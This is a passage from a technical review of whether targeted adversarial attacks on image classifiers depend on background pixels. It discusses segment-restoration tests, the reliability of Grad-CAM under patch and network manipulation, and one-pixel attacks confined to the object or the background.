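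Carter and colleagues report that the pixels selected in ImageNet images are concentrated outside the object. For a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. In a heatmap of 1,000 validation images, the selected pixels clustered along the image borders. The paper does not give the percentage of selected pixels that fall outside the object, so how often this happens is unknown. The border is also only a rough proxy for the background, because a large object can reach the edge of the image.

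Some of the clustering may come from the search method. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border, but they moved towards the centre when Carter and colleagues broke ties between equally dispensable pixels at random. The gradient version of the search, which they used for ImageNet, also selected pixels mostly near the edges on CIFAR-10. They reply that every set passes the threshold, whichever search found it. This is a good defence of the claim that pixels near the border can be sufficient, but it doesn't show that the network needs them, since another set on the pizza might have passed too.

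The sets are also specific to one network. A ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 test images with 94.8 per cent accuracy from the 5 per cent of pixels selected for it, but a second ResNet-18 with a different random start reached 25.8 per cent on the same subsets. A study of an attack computed on a surrogate would therefore have to repeat the selection on the victim.

These results all concern clean images and the evidence for their predicted class. To apply the search to an attack, a researcher can start from the attacked image, use the target class, and replace each removed pixel with its clean value instead of an average. The search then finds a small set of perturbed pixels that is sufficient for the classifier to predict "airliner", and the mask can be used to measure what share of them lies in the background. Every image that combines attacked and clean pixels stays within the original perturbation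 budget, so it looks much more like a normal photograph than one with 90 per cent of its pixels blanked out.

### Restoring segments one at a time

Searching pixel by pixel is expensive, and single pixels rarely matter much in an attack that changes the whole picture. A cheaper procedure ranks larger segments by how much the attack depends on them:

1. Split the image into segments, cutting along the object's outline so that no segment contains both dog and background.
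2. Run the classifier on the attacked image and compute the target margin, which is the target logit minus the highest other logit. The attack succeeds while this is above zero.
3. Restore one segment to its clean pixels, run the classifier again and record the fall in the margin. Repeat for every segment, starting from the full attack each time.
4. Rank the segments by their falls.
5. Restore groups of segments together and compare each joint fall with the sum of the separate ones.

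*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* already carried out much of the third step by removing the perturbation from one grid cell at a time. If the original class stays in second place, a cell's promotion and suppression scores add up to the fall in the target margin when its perturbation is removed.

Joint restoration matters because segments can back each other up. Take an attacked photograph with a margin of 3.0 and a background made up of sky and grass:

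| Segments restored | Target margin | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| Sky | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Grass | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sky and grass | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Restoring the sky and grass together lowers the margin by 3.5, and the classifier no longer outputs "airliner". The two separate falls add up to only 2.5, which would leave a margin of 0.5 and a successful attack. Ranking segments one at a time therefore understates the background's importance. If restoring the dog, a single segment, lowered the margin from 3.0 to 1.0, the dog would rank first, even though the sky and grass together matter more.

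This happens when the two perturbations partly duplicate each other, as in the doubled-up attack. With both segments clean, the margin is −0.5. Perturbing only the sky raises it to 2.0, and perturbing only the grass raises it to 1.5. The sky perturbation therefore adds 2.5 when the grass is clean but only 1.5 when the grass is perturbed, an average of 2.0. The grass perturbation adds 2.0 or 1.0, an average of 1.5. The two averages sum to 3.5, the total effect of perturbing both segments. Averaging a segment's contribution over every order of adding the perturbations gives its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. Here it divides only the background's effect, because the dog stays perturbed throughout.

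Adding the separate falls can also overstate the background's effect. If the sky and grass perturbations only worked together, restoring either one might lower the margin by 2.0, and restoring both might lower it by the same 2.0. The sum would then be 4.0, twice the actual effect.

Fifty segments form 1,225 pairs and more than a million billion possible groups, which is too many to test in full, so researchers would have to test a random sample. They could also use the backward search from Carter and colleagues, repeatedly restoring the segment that matters least and stopping just before the attack fails. The ranking also depends on how the picture is divided. If the sky is cut into ten segments that duplicate each other, each may show almost no fall on its own. Each result also needs an area-matched control.

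### Selecting features inside the network

*Less is More*, by Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), is a study of defences that selects features in the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the final layer that computes the logits. It starts from the observation that attacks cause false activations there. If xₐ is the attacked image, x the clean one and zᵢ an activation in that layer, the change is

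σᵢ = |zᵢ(xₐ) − zᵢ(x)|

The defence masks the 50 activations with the largest changes and classifies the image from the rest. Those 50 are about a tenth of the 512 activations in a standard ResNet-18.

A real defender does not have the clean image, so Ozfatura and colleagues run their compressive counter-adversarial attack on whatever image arrives. The attack uses ten gradient sign steps, within a budget of 8/255, to reduce the sum of the absolute activations in the penultimate layer. One version of the defence compares the activations before and after these steps and masks the ones that changed most. Another classifies the altered image without masking.

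They tested ResNet-18 against untargeted PGD with 20 steps. The baseline was adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images:

| Method | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.33% | 84.68% | 23.87% | 58.97% |
| Mask from the counter-attack | 63.40% | 82.15% | 28.59% | 57.99% |
| Altered image, no mask | 54.63% | 82.00% | 29.30% | 57.58% |

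Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images reached 81.63 per cent with a mask computed from the true clean image. A defender would not have that image, so this figure is only an upper reference point. The mask may reveal information about the clean image, since a variant with softened training labels scored 89.02 per cent under attack, more than the baseline scored on clean images. The practical results also depend on the attacker. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 made little difference, but an attack designed with the counter-attack in mind might be more effective.

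When Ozfatura and colleagues masked the most-changed activations in the adversarially trained baseline only at test time, its accuracy under attack fell from 47.33 to 39.3 per cent. If those activations had carried the attack and little else, masking them should have raised its accuracy. The masking improved accuracy only in networks that had trained with it, so the gains partly reflect what those networks learned to use.

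As with changes to pixels, size is a poor guide to effect, because the effect on the airliner's lead over the dog also depends on the weights. In a network with one linear layer at the end, activation k contributes

(w_airliner,k − w_dog,k) · (zₖ(xₐ) − zₖ(x))

to the rise in that lead, and these contributions add up to the whole rise. An activation that grows by 5 contributes nothing if both weights are 0.3. One that grows by only 0.5 contributes 1.0 if its weights are 1 and −1. Ranking by this product would select the features that carry a targeted attack, whereas σ selects those that an attack disturbs.

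### Tracing a channel back to the background

Even a correct list of channels does not identify where in the image their activations came from. In one example from Ozfatura and colleagues, an attack made the network classify a deer as an airplane. The counter-attack restored the correct label and raised the similarity between the image's penultimate activations and those of the clean image from 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. We cannot tell from these values whether the false activations came from the deer or its surroundings.

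In a ResNet, each penultimate activation is the average of one feature map, so a first step is to see which cells of that map the attack changed. But in a photo of an animal on grass, a cell over the grass can respond to pixels on the animal, because its receptive field is large. One can test whether a channel's change depends on the background perturbation by restoring the background's clean pixels, running the network again and measuring the same channel.

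Suppose an "airliner" attack raises a channel's activation from 0.5 to 2.0, and the channel's weight for "airliner" is 2 higher than its weight for "dog". The channel adds 3.0 points to the airliner's lead over the dog. If restoring the grass lowers the activation to 0.8, the grass perturbation accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 rise, or 2.4 of the 3.0 points. If restoring the dog instead lowers it only to 1.7, the dog's perturbation accounts for the other 0.6 points. As with segments, the two contributions may not sum to the total, and the test needs an area-matched control.

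It also has to be repeated for each image. Some researchers label an internal feature as core if it usually responds to the object and spurious if it usually responds to the surroundings. Those labels describe how the feature behaves on clean images, so they do not show which region's perturbation activated it in an attacked image.

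## Checking whether the attribution can be trusted

Suppose the target-class map of an attacked dog photograph puts 70 per cent of the "airliner" heat on the grass. This figure usually can't be checked against a correct one, because nobody knows in advance which parts of an image a trained network relies on. Researchers therefore test attribution methods indirectly, by checking whether the map depends on the network at all, whether it highlights evidence they planted, whether other methods agree with it, and whether someone could have manipulated it. Randomising the network is an easy way to start because it needs no new images.

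### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The parameter test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version replaces them block by block, starting at the output layer (17 steps for Inception-v3). The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. If a method's maps barely change in either test, they cannot show what the network has learned.

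Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The maps from the two methods that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Results were mixed for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks, both maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the values had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map was close to zero. They conclude that judging maps by eye can be misleading.

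Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to measure the similarity of the Inception-v3 maps, Grad-CAM scored about as high as the two methods that failed. This may be because a Grad-CAM map is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the picture, so it has little fine structure to lose. It is better to run the test on the background share, which is the number that supports the claim here, than on the general resemblance between maps.

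The background share can stay nearly constant when the final layer's weights change. Suppose a network has two feature maps before its final layer. The first has a total activation of 3 on the dog and 6 on the grass, and the second has 2 on the dog and 6 on the grass. If the "airliner" weights are 1 and 0, the background share is 6/9, or 67 per cent. If the weights are 0 and 1, the share is 6/8, or 75 per cent. Any other pair of positive weights gives a share in between, so we can learn almost nothing about "airliner" from a share of 70 per cent. Replacing the final layer's weights with random ones many times would reveal this problem, because many of the random sets would give a similar share.

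Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task. If a photograph shows one centred object, the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The maps then look alike because of the photograph, whichever saliency method produced them.

To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ:

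- They deleted the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77 per cent on this task.

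Guided backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks. In the tasks with two objects, it also highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld tested only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so their results do not change the results for Grad-CAM. They accept that an explanation has to depend on the network, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to choose between methods. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly treats a failure as specific to one combination of method, network and task.

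Passing the test doesn't show that a map is correct. If someone turned every Grad-CAM map upside down, the maps would still change just as much when the weights changed, so they would pass even though they put the heat from the dog's feet in the sky.

### Planting evidence in a known place

A stricter check uses a network trained to rely on a signal that the researcher has planted. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds.

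To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. If the network then put more than 85 per cent of these images in the signal's class, they counted it as relying on the signal. For the comparison networks, the figure had to be below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

They then used SSIM to compare each network's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High similarity counts as a correct detection if the network relies on the tag and as a false alarm if it ignores the tag.

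| Method | Bone age, network uses the tag | Bone age, network ignores the tag | Dog breeds, network uses the tag | Dog breeds, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. All four methods detected the visible tag, but their false-alarm scores were also high. On dog breeds, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag-only map better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when the network relied on it (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, because matching dark areas also raise SSIM. Whatever the cause, a high score on the dog photographs does little to distinguish a network that uses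 the tag from one that does not.

The blurred background is the closest of the three signals to a background attack, such as a small perturbation spread over grass, because both cover a large area and are hard to notice. Adebayo and colleagues report that all four methods struggled to show that a network relied on the blur. If Grad-CAM showed no heat on the grass, that would therefore be weak evidence that the attack does not use it. The comparison is imperfect because a network learns to rely on the blur during training, whereas an attack exploits a network that is already trained, and because Grad-CAM was not among the methods tested.

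As part of the study, 200 people rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half of the design included a warning about possible planted signals. Without the warning, no type of explanation led participants to clearly reject the networks that relied on a signal. With it, only a method that scores named concepts did. Warned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave these networks a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the normal networks. Several of the Grad-CAM findings on attacked images rest on a similar task, in which researchers looked at a few selected maps.

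### A benchmark with movable objects and scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset in which they could control whether the object or the background mattered. They pasted objects from 10 classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from 10 classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared in every type of scene, giving 100,000 images. They then trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

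| Test images | Accuracy, object network | Accuracy, scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The object network therefore needs the object and can do without the scene, while the opposite is true of the scene network. This allows three scores:

- The model contrast score is the average heat on the object in the object network minus the average heat on it in the scene network. It should be large.
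- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less heat than the patch of scene it covers. The remaining images are false positives.
- The input independence rate uses an added patch that still looks like a dog but leaves the logits almost unchanged. It is the share of images in which the heat there stays about the same.

Yang and Kim tested Grad-CAM and several other attribution methods. They found that some methods were more prone to false positives than others, and that the ranking depended on the score. They designed the scores to detect heat wrongly placed on objects. A claim that an attack relies on the background could be wrong if the map wrongly places heat on the scene, and the same two networks could measure that error. The object network's map should put much less heat on the scene than the scene network's map does.

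The input independence rate can also be adapted to attacks because it works with any network and any image. A researcher could change the grass by as much as the attack does while keeping every logit nearly constant. If the heat for "airliner" then moves onto the grass, the map is responding to a change that barely affects the output.

### How much heat an adversarial patch receives

Adversarial patches allow a more direct way to score Grad-CAM under targeted attack. The attacker changes only the pixels inside the patch, so those changes must have made the network output the target class. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) put a patch 64 pixels wide, covering 8.2 per cent of the area, in the corner of each picture, where it would not overlap the main object.

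On 50,000 ImageNet images, ordinary patches made a VGG-19 network output a randomly chosen target class 99.98 per cent of the time. The target-class Grad-CAM maps put 76.26 per cent of their heat inside the patch, an enrichment of about 9. Grad-CAM can therefore locate strong evidence for a target class in the background, at least when the attack concentrates that evidence in a small area.

The other 24 per cent of the heat is not all error, because interpolation and large receptive fields spread heat beyond the patch, and the clean image may already have contained some evidence for the target class.

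Another of their experiments shows that Grad-CAM can miss a patch completely. Subramanya and colleagues trained one patch for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, then tested it on new images. They used GAIN, a VGG-19 network trained with object outlines to improve its Grad-CAM maps. For most classes, most of the heat fell on the patch. But the "bus" patch received 0.0 per cent of the heat, although it produced the target class in 92.6 per cent of cases, and the "potted plant" patch received 1.1 per cent, although it succeeded in 98.7 per cent. These patches were not designed to be hidden from Grad-CAM. So even if a map shows no heat on the grass, changes to the grass may still have caused the prediction.

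### Why agreement between methods is weak support

If several attribution methods put the "airliner" evidence on the grass, how much their agreement strengthens the claim depends on how differently the methods work. In a ResNet, class activation maps, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM reduce to the same formula at the last layer, so they always agree there. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) cite a similar result for pixel-level methods. In ReLU networks without constant terms, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can both reduce to gradient × input.

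Attribution methods with different formulas may still rely on the same information. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) sorts nine methods into three families, based on class activation maps, gradients, and gradients added up along a path. All nine use the network's gradients in some way, and one of the gradient methods, Guided Grad-CAM, also includes a Grad-CAM map. If the gradients are misleading in some part of the image, all nine methods may be wrong there.

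Chaszczewicz describes a more basic objection from research on text models. Using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is already nearly correct. If none of them is, a high correlation only shows that they make similar errors.

Agreement between attribution methods is stronger evidence when one of them uses no gradients. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, for example, the match between class activation maps and the gradient-free method RISE is stronger evidence than the match with Grad-CAM++, which uses the same feature maps as class activation maps.

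### Patches that avoid the heat

Subramanya and colleagues also optimised patches to produce the target class while keeping the Grad-CAM heat away from the patch.

| Network | Heat in ordinary patch | Heat in altered patch | Target reached, ordinary patch | Target reached, altered patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
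| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.90% | 3.2% | 94.34% | 94.70% |

The altered patches received no more Grad-CAM heat than they would in a uniform heatmap, but they still usually fooled the classifier. Hiding the patch from Grad-CAM lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG-19 and did not lower it on GAIN. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably highlight the true cause of a prediction.

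The ResNet-34 result is puzzling because in a ResNet the last-layer map splits the logit exactly among the cells. If the map came from that layer, the positive evidence for the target class could have arisen in cells outside the patch that were responding to the patch through their large receptive fields. The map would then correctly show which cells contributed to the logit but mislead readers about which pixels were responsible.

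The patches were also partly hidden from occlusion, a gradient-free method that slides a small black square over the picture and records how much the target score falls. On GAIN, the patch's share of the occlusion heat fell from 80.44 to 31.59 per cent, although Subramanya and colleagues had optimised the patch against Grad-CAM alone. Agreement between a gradient method and a gradient-free one can therefore also mislead. But 31.59 per cent is still almost four times the patch's share of the area, while Grad-CAM gave the patch only 3.2 per cent of the heat. A researcher comparing the two methods would have noticed that something was wrong.

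Subramanya and colleagues also tested small perturbations of the whole image, capped at 8/255. They computed the heatmap for the original class and measured how often a box around its hot region failed to match the object. The error rate was 66.68 per cent for clean images, 67.74 per cent for an ordinary PGD attack, and 76.02 per cent for an attack that also targeted the map. The ordinary attack therefore barely moved the hot region for the original class. Subramanya and colleagues point out that such results do not necessarily mean the map is wrong, because perturbing the whole image can change the evidence anywhere.

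### Why SentiNet reached the opposite conclusion

*SentiNet*, which uses Grad-CAM to find adversarial patches, concludes that this kind of manipulation is ineffective in practice. The paper tested patches trained with different balances between fooling a VGG-16 network and avoiding heat on the Grad-CAM map. Even at the best balance, only about 10 per cent of the attempts achieved both.

The patches in *SentiNet* had to work on any picture, whereas Subramanya and colleagues optimised most of theirs for a single picture, which is easier. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they also trained 20 hidden patches to work on any picture for GAIN, and none received more than 3.7 per cent of the heat on new images. All but one, the patch for "cow", produced the target class at least 84 per cent of the time. The two studies also used different networks, and GAIN has 20 classes instead of 1,000.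 They defined a hidden patch differently too, with *SentiNet* counting one as hidden if less than half of it overlapped the hot region.

The two studies agree about attacks that change the whole image. *SentiNet* reports that perturbing every pixel can reproduce a chosen heatmap almost exactly, but sets this result aside because its defence assumes an attacker who controls only a small region. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 for the whole photograph has no such restriction, so *SentiNet*'s negative finding gives no assurance about these attacks.

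Ordinary targeted attacks are not designed to control the heatmap, so there is no reason to assume their maps are misleading. But the manipulation experiments show that a Grad-CAM map can fail to reflect what produced the network's output, and the "bus" patch shows that this sometimes happens unintentionally.

### Networks trained to give misleading maps

Someone can also alter the network instead of the images. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks so that their heat maps highlighted the edges of the picture. These networks were no less accurate at telling real irises from fakes (97.7 per cent) than networks trained on regions that people had marked as important (97.2 per cent). The edges of a photograph are mostly background, so such a network could give a high background share for almost any picture.

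This is possible because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose the airliner logit is 14 and all of it comes from cells on the dog. If retraining adds 20 points to every class's logit through cells at the edge, the prediction stays the same, but the airliner logit rises to 34 and 59 per cent of the heat (20/34) lies at the edge. Subtracting another class's map removes the added 20 points.

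DiffGradCAM uses this idea. Instead of the gradient of one logit, it takes the gradient of

Δ = y − β

where y is the logit of the mapped class and β summarises the logits of all the others. Piland and colleagues tried several versions of β, including the mean and the maximum. They retrained four ImageNet networks for one epoch to mislead Grad-CAM, and measured how much the maps of 5,000 images changed. The table gives the mean squared difference between the maps before and after, so a lower value means greater resistance.

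| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM, mean | DiffGradCAM, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.1019 | 0.0460 | 0.1200 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2318 | 0.0567 | 0.0914 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.2549 | 0.0402 | 0.1237 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.1109 | 0.1153 | 0.0860 |

The mean version's maps changed much less than Grad-CAM's on three networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. On unaltered networks, the two methods' maps were almost identical, with a mean squared difference below 0.001.

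A low score in this test doesn't mean that a map is correct. An edge detector would score a perfect 0 but fail the randomisation tests, because its output does not depend on the network. Piland and colleagues also include EigenCAM, whose maps changed less under retraining than Grad-CAM's on three of the four networks. But EigenCAM does not depend on the class, so it cannot show where the evidence for "airliner" is.

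The mean version also barely reflects an attack's effect on the original class. If an attack lowers the dog logit by 10, the mean of the 999 logits other than "airliner" falls by only about 0.01. The maximum version would reflect the change if "dog" is the strongest competitor, but it was less resistant to retraining on most networks. Subtracting the dog's map from the airliner's is a simpler and direct way to answer the question.

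Piland and colleagues tested altered networks, not attacked images, so their warning matters most to researchers who use a network from a source they do not trust.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their main layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers combine information across all the tokens. To apply Grad-CAM, researchers arrange the tokens in the original positions of their squares and treat the numbers at the same place in every list as one feature map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes this method.

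*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers. It found that researchers often treat this as a trivial extension, without stating which layer they use, which output they differentiate, how they rebuild the grid or how they combine the values.

Grad-CAM can produce a blank map if it is applied at the wrong layer. Many vision transformers compute the logits from a separate class token, so the image tokens no longer affect the output after the last attention layer, and their gradients there are zero. The researcher has to use the image tokens from before that layer.

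*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) measured how well Grad-CAM works on a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, that classifies defect patterns on silicon wafers. It used a deletion test, which removes parts of the image in order, starting with those the Grad-CAM heatmap marks as most important. The score is the network's average confidence as the parts are removed. If the heatmap is accurate, confidence falls quickly and the score is low.

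| Map on ViT-Tiny | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.492 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.367 |
| Attention rollout, all layers | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM did no better than a random order. The transformer may not be the cause, since Grad-CAM scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on convolutional networks in the same study. The study used wafer maps, which look nothing like photographs, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

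Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, scored much better. But it does not use a class score, so it gives the same map for "dog" and "airliner". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists variants that add class gradients to the attention weights, such as Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. These could at least produce a map for a target class.

Even an accurate token map would be hard to relate to pixels. After a few attention layers, a token over the grass can carry information from anywhere in the picture, including the dog. This problem is at least as serious as the one caused by large receptive fields in convolutional networks.

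### A checklist for claims about the background

Before using a background share as evidence about an attack, a researcher can run these checks on the same network and images:

1. **Settings.** State the class, the layer and the score behind the map. For a transformer, also state how the tokens became a grid.
2. **Random weights.** Replace the final layer with random weights many times and compute the background share each time. If the trained network's share is typical of these, it does not locate the evidence for the target class.
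3. **Planted patch.** Put an adversarial patch for the same target class on the grass, then on the dog. The heat should follow the patch.
4. **Inert change.** Perturb the grass as strongly as the attack does while keeping the logits constant. The background share should barely change.
5. **A method without gradients.** Repeat the measurement with occlusion or RISE. Agreement adds a little support, and a large disagreement is a reason to distrust both maps.
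6. **Manipulation.** Check whether the attack or the network's training included any term that controls the heatmap.
7. **Clean pixels.** Restore the clean grass and the clean dog in turn and record the prediction. This tests the effect of each region directly, so its result should take precedence over the map's.

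## Attacking or restoring only one region

A Grad-CAM map can mislead about which pixels produced a prediction, but an experimenter can also change the pixels and run the classifier again. The experimenter can let the attack alter only the grass, or let it alter the whole photograph and then put the clean grass back. Either way, the experimenter knows exactly which pixels differ from the clean photograph, so coarse grids and large receptive fields don't affect the result.

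### Running the two tests

The sufficiency test confines the attack to one region from the start:

1. Draw the object mask and choose the target class before attacking.
2. Run the targeted attack, and after every step set the perturbation to zero outside the region.
3. Count a success only if the classifier outputs the target class.
4. Repeat with the other region, and with random regions of the same area as each.

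The necessity test starts from a finished attack on the whole image. The experimenter restores the clean background, then the clean object, then random regions of matching area, starting from the full attack each time. After each restoration, the experimenter records the target margin and the predicted class.

The predicted class matters in the necessity test because an attack can fail in two ways. If restoring the grass brings back "dog", the dog region still had enough evidence for "dog" to score above every other class. If the classifier switches to a third class, such as "kite", the changes to the dog were enough to suppress "dog" but not to produce "airliner".

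The result also depends on when the attack stops. Many attacks stop as soon as the target class scores highest, perhaps by 0.1 points. Restoring almost any part of the image would then undo the attack, so both regions would look necessary. Running every attack for a fixed number of steps, and reporting how much restoration lowers the target class's margin as well as how many attacks it undoes, reduces this problem.

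### Restoring pixels and blanking them

Researchers often remove a region's influence by blanking it (painting it white, black or grey). Blanking changes the picture far more than restoring does. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, restoring a pixel changes each of its three colour values by at most 16 steps. Painting a mid-grey pixel white changes each value by about 128 steps, which is eight times that limit and 64 times the energy.

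Painting the grass white in an attacked photograph removes the perturbation there, but it also removes the grass and adds a large white shape with sharp edges. Suppose "airliner" leads "dog" by 4 points. The perturbation in the grass supplies 2 of those points, the grass itself supplies 1, and a white area of that shape would lower the lead by another 2. Restoring the clean grass leaves a lead of 2, so the attack still succeeds. If a researcher painted the grass white instead, the lead would fall to −1 and the attack would fail, which would wrongly suggest that the perturbation in the grass was necessary.

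Some defences blank the background. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work that used the object's coordinates to mask out the background, which stopped some known attacks. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* describes two later defences, one that eliminates the background and one that blurs it. Blanking makes sense for a defender, who has no clean copy of the picture. But its success is weak evidence that an attack needed the background, since the classifier may have recovered partly because the background was gone. A researcher who made the attacked image also has the clean one, and can restore the original pixels instead.

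### Painting over the carrier

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, the study that added a second object (the carrier) to the background of each picture, also tested blanking out the carrier. The researchers used the 1,200 attacked images in which they had pasted the subject onto a generated background, half with a carrier from the target class and half with one from another class. They located the carrier by hand, drew a box around it, and painted the box pure white except where it overlapped the subject. This was possible for 1,163 images. In the others, the subject hid the carrier or the researchers could not locate it reliably.

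Whitening lowered the target logit in 1,143 of the 1,163 images, or 98.3 per cent. Many attacks also failed:

| Carrier | Attacks that had reached the target class | Attacks that failed after whitening | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of the target class | 575 | 314 | 54.6% |
| Object of another class | 555 | 283 | 51.0% |
| Both | 1,130 | 597 | 52.8% |

In one example, an attack made ResNet-50 classify a dog as an ambulance with 11.47 per cent probability. After whitening, the probability fell to 0.75 per cent and "ambulance" dropped to tenth place.

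These results show that the area around the carrier often mattered to the prediction, but they don't show why. The whitening removed the carrier, the perturbation on it and some of the surrounding scene together. The researchers don't describe a control with an equally large white box elsewhere in the background. The target logit fell further when they removed a larger portion of the carrier (a rank correlation of 0.774), but larger white boxes might have that effect anywhere.

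The two failure rates are close. If the attacks had depended mainly on a recognisable object of the target class, removing a real castle should have broken many more "castle" attacks than removing another object. The small gap could mean that the perturbation around the carrier mattered more than the carrier's identity, or that a white box disrupts about half of such attacks whatever it covers. Copying the clean carrier back into the attacked image would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the perturbation but keep the object.

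The other 533 attacks (47.2 per cent) still produced the target class without the carrier. For these, the subject and the remaining background were enough.

### One-pixel attacks on the object and on the background

*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) provides the strongest published evidence against the background claim. The researchers let an attack change one pixel to any colour, first anywhere in the image, then only on the object, and then only in the background. They drew the object and background masks with GrabCut, a segmentation program that a person guides by hand. They used 500 CIFAR-10 test images for each of three networks: AllConv, NiN (both small convolutional networks) and VGG-16. In the targeted version, they tried to turn each image into each of the nine other classes, making 4,500 attempts per network, and counted an attempt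 as a success only if the network predicted the intended class.

The attack used differential evolution, a method that does not need gradients. It starts with 400 random candidates (each a position and a colour), combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that score better. To confine the attack to a chosen region, the researchers restored every pixel outside that region before scoring a candidate, so a candidate outside it had no effect.

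| Network | Attack | Success, whole picture | Success, object only | Success, background only | Relative fall, object only | Relative fall, background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | Targeted | 2.93% | 2.91% | 1.78% | 0.7% | 39.2% |
| NiN | Targeted | 5.91% | 5.56% | 2.71% | 5.9% | 54.1% |
| VGG-16 | Targeted | 22.78% | 22.33% | 8.82% | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| AllConv | Untargeted | 12.80% | 11.80% | 6.20% | 7.8% | 51.6% |
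| NiN | Untargeted | 21.00% | 19.20% | 9.80% | 8.6% | 53.3% |
| VGG-16 | Untargeted | 43.40% | 41.60% | 18.20% | 4.1% | 58.1% |

Averaged over the three networks, confining a targeted attack to the object cut its success rate by 2.86 per cent in relative terms, and confining it to the background cut it by 51.56 per cent. For untargeted attacks, the relative falls were 6.84 and 54.32 per cent. The targeted attack rarely succeeded even without these restrictions, so its absolute falls were smaller, averaging 0.27 percentage points for the object and 6.10 points for the background.

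One-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 show no consistent sign that targeted attacks use the background more than untargeted ones. When attacks were confined to the background, the relative fall in success was smaller for targeted attacks on AllConv but slightly larger on the other two networks. A smaller fall on all three would have fit the idea that targeted attacks can use the background more because the evidence for a new class could lie anywhere in the image.

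That may not hold for more distant targets. The targeted attack could often make VGG-16 classify a dog as a cat, but hardly ever as a ship. Most of its successes were therefore probably with classes that an untargeted attack would also have reached. Making a classifier label a dog "airliner" is more like the ship case, where one-pixel attacks produced few successes to compare.

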